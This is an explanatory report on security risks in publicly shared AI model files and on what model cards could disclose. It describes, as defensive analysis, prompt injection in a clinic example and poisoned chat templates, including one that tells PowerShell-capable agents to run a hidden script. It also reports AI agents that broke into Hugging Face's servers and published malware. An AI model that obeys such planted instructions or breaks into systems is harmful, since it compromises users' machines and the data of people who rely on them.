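# Model cards and security disclosures for publicly available AI models

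## Public models, model cards and the argument for a standard

A public model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run. The most important file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A large language model, which reads and writes text, has billions of them. Developers train the model with a software library such as PyTorch, then release a file of its weights with some configuration. Users load the weights into a similar library to query the model. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five engineers at the software company Red Hat, describes such models as mostly data with some code, whereas ordinary software is mostly code.

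Most public models sit on a hub, a website that hosts them for download. Hugging Face owns the main one. The company began by making chatbots in 2016, and the chip maker Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Each model on the hub has its own repository, a folder with its weights, configuration, documentation and sometimes code.

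Not all public models are open source, though people often call them that. The developer of an open-weight model has released the weights but may have withheld the training data and code. Open source in the stricter sense also requires the code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that public availability does not necessarily imply meaningful openness. Sidhpurwala and colleagues avoid that dispute by using "public model" for any publicly available model, whatever its licence. The term suits discussions of risk because the licence doesn't change the damage a tampered file can do.

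### Reuse, and a running example

Few people who use public models train one from scratch. They start from a base model that somebody else released and make a derivative, usually in one of these ways:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data. A cheaper variant trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the unchanged original.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, for instance by averaging them.
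- Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is the difference between a server and a good desktop computer.
- Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model need not contain any of the old one's weights, so its files may hold no trace of where its behaviour came from.

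In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. They found that fine-tuning is common, especially with smaller models, and that memory shortages lead people to use quantisation.

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A laboratory trains and releases a base model. A small firm fine-tunes that model on customer-service conversations and publishes the result. A volunteer unconnected to either quantises the firm's model so that it fits on an office computer, and uploads the copy. A clinic downloads the volunteer's copy and uses it to build a help desk that answers patients' questions about appointments and prescriptions. The clinic has never dealt with the laboratory and may not know its name.

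The volunteer is the least familiar figure in this chain and perhaps the most typical. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models*, the hub's list of trending models, showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and 1.38 million for a quantised copy that another account had uploaded. It also listed two more derivatives whose names advertised the removal of the model's refusals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report that Hugging Face published in August, found that the team behind Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

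### The model card

The clinic depends largely on the model card to learn about its copy. A model card is the document a publisher releases with a model to describe its uses, training, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, introduced the idea in response to failures in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have known this because the systems came with almost no documentation of how they performed on different people. Makers of electronic components had long published datasheets with test results under different conditions. The paper proposed a similar document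 for trained models, one or two pages long, with results broken down by group.

They proposed nine sections.

| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training method, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users; uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary |
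| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them; decision thresholds; uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and their preparation |
| Training data | The same for the training data, or basic distributions if the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, bearing on human life, risks and harms, mitigations, especially fraught uses |
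| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as further tests that the results call for |

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as demonstrations. One described a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. The card compares the first version, which performed badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the fifth, which did much better. The other described a detector of smiles in photographs. It records that the developers fine-tuned a network already trained for face recognition, but it does not identify that network. This omission was minor in 2018 but would be serious for the clinic, which is three steps away from the laboratory.

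Security has no section of its own in the model card framework. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) concludes that it comes in only under ethical considerations, through the prompts on risks, harms and mitigations, and that even there it is not the focus. None of the original prompts names security, and the framework dates from a time when the worry was honest error by a model's own makers. Under model details, Mitchell and colleagues did ask for a version number, so that readers could tie known bugs to the right release, and a contact address. Anyone who finds a security flaw needs both. But a developer could complete all nine sections conscientiously without mentioning tampering, code hidden in the files, or who could have altered the weights on their way to the user.

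Users do not seem to be demanding the missing information either. Liu and colleagues sorted discussions on the hub into seventeen subcategories, none of which is about security. Access and licensing came up 137 times, documentation 72 times, and bias and content moderation four times.

On Hugging Face the card is a text file called README.md in the model's repository. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the company's guide, explains, the file has two parts. The body is free prose for human readers. Above it sits a header in YAML, a simple format of labelled lines that software can read, and the hub uses these lines to display the licence, link the datasets and let visitors filter models. The header of the volunteer's card might look like this:

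```
license: apache-2.0
language: en
base_model: small-firm/service-model-27b
base_model_relation: quantized
```

The third line gives the clinic one step of the model's lineage, the record of which models and data it was made from. To trace the model back to the laboratory, the clinic has to open the firm's page, where the firm may not have filled in the same line. The relation in the fourth line can be a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version, but the guide lists no value for distillation. The guide also describes a tag that puts a warning in front of the page for models unsuitable for some audiences, but it describes no field for security.

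Model cards are voluntary. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says they are not required but encourages publishers to fill in what they can. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Current proposals to build security disclosures on model cards have the same limitation, because an attacker can also write a card.

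### Security and safety

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want separate terms for security and safety problems. They define a security vulnerability as a flaw in an AI system that results from an exploitable weakness and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected components. A safety hazard is "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design, and it may result in harmful content, biased decisions or injury. The clinic would have a security problem if somebody altered the weights before it downloaded them, so that the help desk gave out a false telephone number. If the help desk advised a patient to double a dose without anybody having tampered with the model, that would be a safety problem.

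The Red Hat engineers give several reasons for handling vulnerabilities and hazards separately. A vulnerability is in the product from the start and can be exploited once someone finds it, much as in ordinary software, whereas a hazard may emerge years after release because society's view of acceptable output shifts. The two also call for different expertise. Security teams know networks and cryptography, while the people who know about harmful content have mostly worked in the trust and safety departments of social media companies. The engineers therefore propose separate, parallel processes that share information.

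Prompt injection fits neither process neatly. An attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. If a patient uploads a letter containing hidden instructions, the help desk might reveal another patient's appointments, which is a security failure because it breaches confidentiality. Or it might tell the patient to stop taking a medicine, which is a safety failure. The weakness and the method of attack are the same in both cases. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use prompt injection to show how security and safety issues can overlap. They accept that a model's maker will often have to sort incoming reports, because it can't expect reporters to know which kind of problem they have found.

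Their definitions have two consequences for documentation. The first is that the volunteer cannot list every vulnerability the clinic will face, because they attribute vulnerabilities to systems, not models. By their definition, a model's ability to produce unsafe images is not a vulnerability in an application that never uses it to generate images. Some vulnerabilities arise only when the clinic connects the model to its appointment book.

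Hazards raise a more awkward problem because they depend on the intent and scope the publisher declares. A publisher who declares a narrow scope is responsible for few hazards, and one who publishes no model card is, on a strict reading, responsible for none. The definition works only if cards exist and are specific, which is much of the reason Red Hat's engineers want a model card specification with a minimum set of required fields.

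### The argument in four premises

The case for a common standard of disclosure can be set out as follows.

1. People build on public models at a scale that rules out vetting each one.
2. Important risks cannot be seen from the download.
3. Publishers can state facts that would let users act.
4. Without a common standard these facts go missing, or users cannot compare them.

Therefore publishers should document public models, and report their flaws, to a common standard.

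The argument needs all four premises. If somebody could vet every model, users could rely on the verdict instead of documentation. If the risks were visible in the files, a scanner would be enough. The third premise fails wherever the publisher does not know the relevant fact or lies about it. If publishers already disclosed the right things in comparable form, a standard would only add work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues focus mostly on the fourth premise. The first needs some revision, though people tend to accept it without examining it.

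### How many models, and how much reuse

The number of public models supports the argument for a standard. A copy of Hugging Face's model list from 28 October 2026 shows 3,192,960 models. The company's spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*, put the total for 2025 at more than two million models and the number of users at 13 million. Its August report, as described by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), showed the number of public models rising from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, a net gain of about 2,500 a day. Spending one working day on each additional model would require about 2,500 reviewers working seven days a week.

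Much of this growth consists of models made from other models. According to Constellation Research, an analyst firm, the August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models on the hub, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Qwen count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with that daily rate. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, in a statement to Fortune (2026). It may be including copies outside Hugging Face or using a looser definition, and the hub's own count is safer to use.

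Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. According to August figures reported by 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the model repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Hugging Face's spring report has the top 200 models taking 49.6% of downloads. This concentration seriously weakens the first premise as it stands. One and a half per cent of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories. Reviewing them at one working day each would take roughly 200 person-years, which is expensive but possible for an industry in which a single hub sells for $12.93 billion. One person could review the top 200 in a year. If the aim were to cover most downloads, central vetting would be feasible, and it might well do more good than a standard covering three million models, most of them rarely downloaded.

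It would not help the clinic much, though. The volunteer's copy is probably among the 85.6%, and a review of the laboratory's base model does not cover what the firm and the volunteer did to it afterwards. Download counts are also a poor guide to how many people a model affects, because a file that 150 people have downloaded may be used to answer thousands of patients, and a popular file's total may come from automated systems that download it repeatedly. Reviews also go out of date. On the October list, one trending model had changed eight minutes before the list was copied and another thirteen minutes before, so a review of last week's files may not apply to today's.

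A simpler objection is that the clinic only has to vet one model, or perhaps the ten on its shortlist, rather than three million. This is right, so the size of the hub alone cannot establish the first premise. The figures support a narrower claim, that no hub or outside reviewer is likely to have examined the particular copy a small user picks. That user therefore has to judge it alone. A hospital group with its own security staff might manage this, but a clinic with one part-time technician will read the volunteer's page, look at the number of downloads, and try the model on a few questions.

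## Model files that can run code

The clinic's technician has to load the volunteer's copy before trying it on a few questions. With some models, loading alone can run a stranger's program on the clinic's computer. The program has the same access as the technician, so it might copy the appointment book, collect saved passwords or open a connection that lets someone else type commands. All this can happen before the model answers any questions, and its answers may still be perfectly good.

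Code that comes with a model may be in the weights file or in a separate script in the repository. A flaw in the library that reads the weights may also allow code to run.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file. Some instructions call a function by name, using arguments from the file. Python needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but they can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. An attacker only has to add one such call to a model's file. PyTorch's traditional format is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside.

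*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts fifteen model formats by whether an attacker can put code in them. Opening a file in pickle or one of four closely related formats can run arbitrary code. Four formats used with the TensorFlow and Keras libraries carry some risk because they allow custom components that may contain code. There was no known way to inject code into the other six, which include safetensors, which holds only weights, and GGUF, the format the volunteer would probably choose.

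Attackers still use pickle. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a file uploaded on 27 March 2026 that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had 108 downloads when Ali reported it three days later, and Hugging Face then removed it. Anyone who checked the file's size could have noticed that, at 10.2 kilobytes, it was far too small to hold a language model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a second repository with harmful pickles, which Ali found in May. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but people could still download it.

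PyTorch has reduced the danger. Since version 2.6, its loading function by default refuses pickle instructions outside an approved set. However, users can turn this off, and many will have older versions installed.

### Code in the repository and flaws in the loader

Some legitimate models also require users to run code written by strangers. A configuration file can describe a network built from standard parts, but a laboratory that invents a new part has to supply the Python code for it so that users don't have to write it themselves. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. The user names a repository and sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The library then downloads the repository's Python files along with the weights and imports the ones with certain names,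 which runs them with the user's privileges.

Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a legitimate and widely used model whose repository contains such a script. Because legitimate models also need this permission, a request for it is not evidence of an attack, and attackers can exploit this. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which somebody copies a harmless model, alters its script, and republishes it as an improved version. Users let the script run, as they would have for the original. An attacker who has taken over a respected account needs to do even less to persuade them.

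A user who leaves the option off relies on the library to enforce that choice. In 2026 this enforcement failed in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, because the library made its trust check first and loaded the code later. If what it loaded differed from what it had checked, code could run that the user never agreed to.

Flaws in loading libraries can also make an ordinary-looking weights file dangerous to open. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes such a flaw in a Hugging Face library of image models. A malicious file could run code on the machine that opened it. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixed the problem, so a technician can check in about a minute whether an installed copy has the fix.

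### What safetensors fixes

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains a header and then the weights, arranged in arrays called tensors. The header gives each tensor's name, shape and position. The file contains no instructions for a loader to carry out, so loading it cannot run code as loading a pickle file can. Düzgün (2026), a researcher with the security project Malspark, explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the format also prevents the cruder trick of attaching a program to the end of a file. The safetensors loader rejects any file that its declared tensors do not fill exactly, whereas GGUF loaders ignore surplus bytes.

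Safetensors does not secure the other files in a repository, and a model with safetensors weights can still need a Python script to run. A file format also cannot guarantee that the software reading it is free of bugs. GGUF holds no loadable code either, but OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an arithmetic error in the GGUF reader of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A crafted file could make the program read and write memory out of bounds. The entry rates the severity at 8.9 out of 10.

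The weights themselves can also be harmful. According to Düzgün, researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights, although it does nothing until another program extracts it. Someone can also train a backdoor into the weights, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and saving the model as a safetensors file does not remove the backdoor.

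### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous text, so the software that runs it uses a chat template to convert the conversation into that form before each reply. The template marks who wrote each message and may add standing instructions. It is a short program in a language called Jinja2, with conditions and loops. GGUF stores the template inside the model file, while safetensors and PyTorch repositories keep it in a separate text file.

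In llama.cpp and similar programs, the template runs in a restricted engine and, unlike a pickle, cannot reach the operating system. But it still determines what the model reads. Suppose the volunteer's template added an instruction to give out a certain telephone number whenever a patient's message mentioned a refill. The patient would see only the question and the answer, and the technician would notice nothing in testing unless a trial question mentioned a refill. If the clinic had also made the model an agent by connecting it to tools that send messages or run commands, the added text could also lead it to take those actions.

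Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described this attack in July 2025 and later tested it on 18 models and four inference engines. It warned that a repository's page can display a clean template while the file people download contains a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, told Pillar they did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms and left the vetting to users.

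Not every program uses the restricted engine. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* reports a flaw in SGLang, a server program for language models, that let a template in a model file run commands on the server. This made a malicious template as dangerous as a pickle file for users of unpatched copies.

### The Malspark case

Until November 2026, poisoned chat templates were known mainly from laboratory research. Düzgün then found five Hugging Face repositories, from two accounts, that used them in real attacks.

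The account Mir2k created fourteen repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are derivatives with the refusals removed. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) date the uploads to 22 and 24 November. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after its last tensor. The models worked normally because llama.cpp and similar software read only the parts of the file that the header lists. The chat templates contained no malicious code.

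On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a line of commands for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Loading the model did not start the hidden program, but a user who copied and ran that line would extract it from the model file and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

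People who had downloaded a model before 26 November therefore already had the trojan on their disks, but not the text that would lead them to run it. The updated version added that text. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) wrongly describes the early files as completely clean, which could mislead anyone deciding whether an old download is safe to keep.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with no program attached. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

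The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,488 of a single Mir2k model. 黃 gives a total of 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face had taken all five down. Düzgün counts the downloads as "victims" in the article's title but acknowledges in the text that the hub does not count people. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. On 29 November Cornelißen found a copy of one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

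### Flagged, exploitable and malicious

One scan of the hub found five malicious repositories among more than three million. Other scans have produced far larger numbers, but they measured different things.

Zhao and colleagues built a system called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug unpacks pickle files and some Keras files, extracts any code, and traces how data moves through it, for instance from a saved password to a network connection. It then compares the code with known attack patterns. It found 91 malicious models among about 705,000, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets, which at the time could include their own loading code.

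Siddiq and colleagues did a broader count, searching five hubs for repositories with custom loading code and analysing about 45,000. They excluded scripts that would never run during loading and scanned the rest with three programs that look for insecure coding habits and a fourth that looks for malware signatures. They note that insecure habits, such as using an outdated cryptographic function, do not always amount to exploitable vulnerabilities. Even an exploitable vulnerability may be an honest mistake that no attacker has used.

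Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had scanned more than four million models by 2025 and flagged about 51,700 as unsafe or suspicious. The scanned total is about twice the number of models on the hub that year, so it must include several versions of many of them. The share of repositories with a flag was probably higher than the rate in the table below.

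| Scan | What it counted | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and colleagues | Repositories with custom loading code | about 45,000 | more than 2.1 million on five hubs | under 2.2% |
| Protect AI | Models flagged as unsafe or suspicious | about 51,700 | more than 4 million | under 1.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models judged malicious, mostly a matter of pickle | 91 | about 705,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
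| Düzgün | Malicious GGUF models | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 |

The share that Protect AI flagged is about a hundred times the share that MalHug judged malicious. The two scans covered different files at different times with different methods, so this gap doesn't mean that 99 flags in 100 were false alarms. But treating Protect AI's figure as a number of malicious models is a large and unsupported inference.

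Düzgün's rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Only GGUF files could have contributed to the count, and Faisal reports that the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories, which makes the rate among them 1 in 45,000. The result provides little information about pickles. If MalHug's rate from 2024 still held, which nobody has shown, a hub of today's size would have about 420 malicious models of the kind MalHug detects.

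The word "malicious" needs some care, because researchers also upload attacks to test the hub's defences or to claim rewards. Researchers at the software security company JFrog, cited in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), judge an upload by what its payload does. They argue that researchers' demonstrations usually do no harm, whereas code that gives a stranger control of the user's machine is dangerous whoever wrote it. That seems the right test for the clinic, which cannot ask uploaders about their motives.

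### Why scanners miss files

Many scanners use a blocklist of functions that a model file should not call. Blocklists produce false alarms because ordinary code uses many of the same functions. MalHug's list of unsafe calls, for example, includes those for opening a file and for joining two parts of a file path, so it treats a match only as a reason to analyse the code further. Blocklists also miss attacks that use an unlisted function or hide a listed one.

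A scanner may also fail to read the file. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used to scan pickle files, had not flagged. According to Help Net Security, the uploader had compressed them with 7z instead of ZIP and had deliberately broken the pickle partway through. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious call near the start ran before Python reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the break and missed the dangerous function before it. The models seem to have been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

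Pickle scanners could not detect the Malspark files because they contained no pickle. Antivirus software raised no alert on them either, according to ThreatRoundup. In one file, the attacker had compressed the trojan so that no recognisable signature remained. Cornelißen also notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. The volunteer's 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-weight model would be over six times that size.

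The risks in the Malspark case could be seen from the download, although the second premise of the argument for a standard is that important risks cannot be. The header of a GGUF file shows where the weights should end, so a program can check for extra bytes without running the model. The template is readable text. Pillar Security calls the obstacle practical rather than technical, since few people treat templates as code that needs a security review. For these risks, better scanning could do much of what a disclosure standard is meant to do, without depending on the publisher's honesty.

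### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face's own servers also open files from strangers when they process datasets that users upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system broke in through a malicious dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the attackers were OpenAI models, which took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

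The disclosure of 16 July described two ways of running code, a dataset loader and a template injection. According to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the first exposed files and only the second ran code. The dataset used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers that lets one file refer to data stored in another. The attacker's file referred to files on Hugging Face's own server, and the processing software followed the reference and returned their contents, including passwords and access tokens. The code ran through a separate flaw, in which the software evaluated text from the dataset as a Jinja2 template, and this time the template could reach the operating system. The intruder then collected further credentials and moved through several internal clusters of servers.

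The HDF Group, the organisation behind HDF5, stresses in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code and behaved as documented. A file can therefore contain no code and still expose secrets if the software that opens it follows every reference. The documentation that mattered was the format's, and its readers would have been the engineers who wrote the processing software. A fuller description of the dataset would not have helped, since the attacker would have written it.

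Hugging Face closed the code-execution paths and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. An intruder with access to those models could have altered files under the names of honest publishers without changing the model cards.

### What a publisher could declare

Based on the cases above, a publisher could put four facts in a model card: the file format, whether the model needs custom code, which version of the loading library fixes known flaws, and a hash of the chat template. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

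Readers need little trust in a publisher's declaration of the file format, because a hub can read the format from the files and correct a false entry. The declaration is still useful as a commitment. If the firm in the running example states that its repository will only ever contain safetensors files, a pickle file that later appears there is a reason for alarm. But a malicious publisher could truthfully declare GGUF, as Mir2k could have done, and gain some credibility from the format's good reputation.

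If the publisher states that the model needs no custom code, the technician can leave custom code disabled, and loading the model then tests the claim. An attacker would state that the model does need custom code and give a plausible reason, such as a new architecture. This model card field would be more useful if it also named the exact version of the scripts the publisher reviewed, because scripts can change after the card is written.

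The maintainers of a library such as llama.cpp are better placed than the laboratory that released a model to announce which version fixes a flaw, because the laboratory may have stopped updating its model card long before anyone finds the flaw. An attacker could also exploit a model card's version field by claiming that the model works only with an older release that still has the flaw.

The template hash would have been the most relevant field in the Malspark case, but its usefulness depends on who supplies it. Mir2k could have published a correct hash of the clean template on 22 November and a correct hash of the poisoned one four days later. Cornelißen observes that a hash can show that a file has not changed, but not that it is harmless. A clinic that had recorded the hash of the first version and refused the update would have avoided the poisoned template, but would still have had a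 trojan on its disk.

Comparing the volunteer's template with the laboratory's would work better. Pillar Security counted over 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 2,600 of which had distinct chat templates. If most of the others use an upstream template unchanged, matching hashes would clear them automatically and leave few enough for people to read. A template in which an honest volunteer had fixed a mistake would also fail the comparison, and the volunteer would have to explain the change.

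An attacker can fill in any of these fields with little effort. In November 2026 JFrog reported on an AI agent that had published malicious models, and such an agent can also write a complete model card for each one. The laboratory's hash helps the clinic only because it comes from someone other than the uploader, and the clinic must still verify that the hash came from the laboratory.

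## Who published a model and whether the files are theirs

A hash from the laboratory is useful only if the clinic knows that the laboratory issued it. Security advice often tells users to download models from a trusted source, but that phrase covers three separate questions: who published the files, whether anyone has changed them since, and whether the publisher is honest and competent. The owner of the Mir2k account planted the trojan and rewrote the templates, so those repositories were dangerous even though nobody else had tampered with them. If the intruder of July 2026 had altered the laboratory's files on the hub, the clinic would have had dangerous files from an honest publisher. Even if the clinic confirms that the firm published a file and nobody has changed it, the firm may have trained the model badly.

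### Impersonation

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. By early May an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the fake and explained how it worked in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The one difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested a file integrity check. On Windows, that function downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

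The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

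Almost everything on the copied model card was true of OpenAI's model. An unsigned card can make a fake more convincing, and a disclosure standard that only adds fields would make this worse. It would give impostors more text to copy, and users who treat a thorough card as a sign of a careful publisher would be easier to fool.

Popularity and account age are poor evidence of who published a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in late November 2026 in which accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The attackers also used 175 Hugging Face accounts, most registered the year before.

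Some impostors use account names unrelated to the publisher's. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, spread over seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular one, qwen2-tiny from an account called MENXIANGYU, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto warns that this is not a count of infected servers, but the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, so some servers were infected. The account name doesn't resemble Qwen, which suggests that the attacker relied on people searching for a model by name without checking who uploaded it.

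Removing accounts stops such campaigns only briefly. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, took down the first wave of Qwen2 fakes, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the AI agent that JFrog caught in November published a fake Llama model, then returned five hours later under a new name with another malicious repository.

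Typosquatting, in the narrow sense, means registering a name that people will mistake for a well-known one. Hugging Face names have two parts, as in google-bert/bert-base-uncased, an example from *TypoSmart* (2025). The first part identifies the account, and anyone can reuse the second part under their own account. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on the hub with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 potential squatters, of which 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics. That is about 164 models, or one in 6,200 of those compared. The count excludes imitations of less popular models and fakes from accounts that nobody had suspected.

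Name checks would also produce many false alarms, because honest derivatives are supposed to have similar names. The volunteer's copy, for example, ought to include the name of the firm's model so that people can find it. Hugging Face has a process for verifying organisations, according to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face*. This could help the clinic recognise the laboratory, and perhaps the firm, but not a private volunteer.

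### Abandoned names

An account name can also pass to a new owner. When the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, anyone can register the name again, according to *Model Namespace Reuse* by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Software that loads a model by name will then fetch whatever the new owner has uploaded under that name.

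If a model disappears along with its owner's account, its users get an error message and may look into it. They get no such warning if the owner first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company acquisition. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users' software keeps working and they have no reason to switch to the new name. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model.

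Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned account names, uploaded models that opened a connection back to them, and gained access to the environments where the services ran those models. Google has since begun scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim.

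They found such references in model cards too. In the running example, the volunteer's card identifies the firm's model only as `small-firm/service-model-27b`. If the firm goes out of business and deletes its account, that line could lead the clinic to a stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend loading a specific commit, a saved version of the repository, instead of the current one. Hugging Face keeps repositories in Git, a version-control system that identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents. An attacker who takes over the firm's name cannot in practice create different files with the same commit identifier, so loading would fail instead of fetching the wrong model. For the same reason, the lineage line in a model card would be safer if it gave the commit as well as the name.

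### How model signing works

A commit identifier identifies the exact files but not who made them. Model signing links the files to a publisher. The firm would sign its fine-tuned model as follows.

1. The firm's software computes a hash of every file in the repository.
2. The software writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that covers all the files and metadata in a model's repository.
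3. The firm signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the firm holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. One signature protects all the files, because a changed file no longer matches the manifest.
4. A certificate connects the key to the firm. The firm can use a certificate from its own system, or it can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, an employee logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login.
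5. Sigstore records the identity and the signature in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The firm can watch this log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.
6. Before loading the model, the clinic's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

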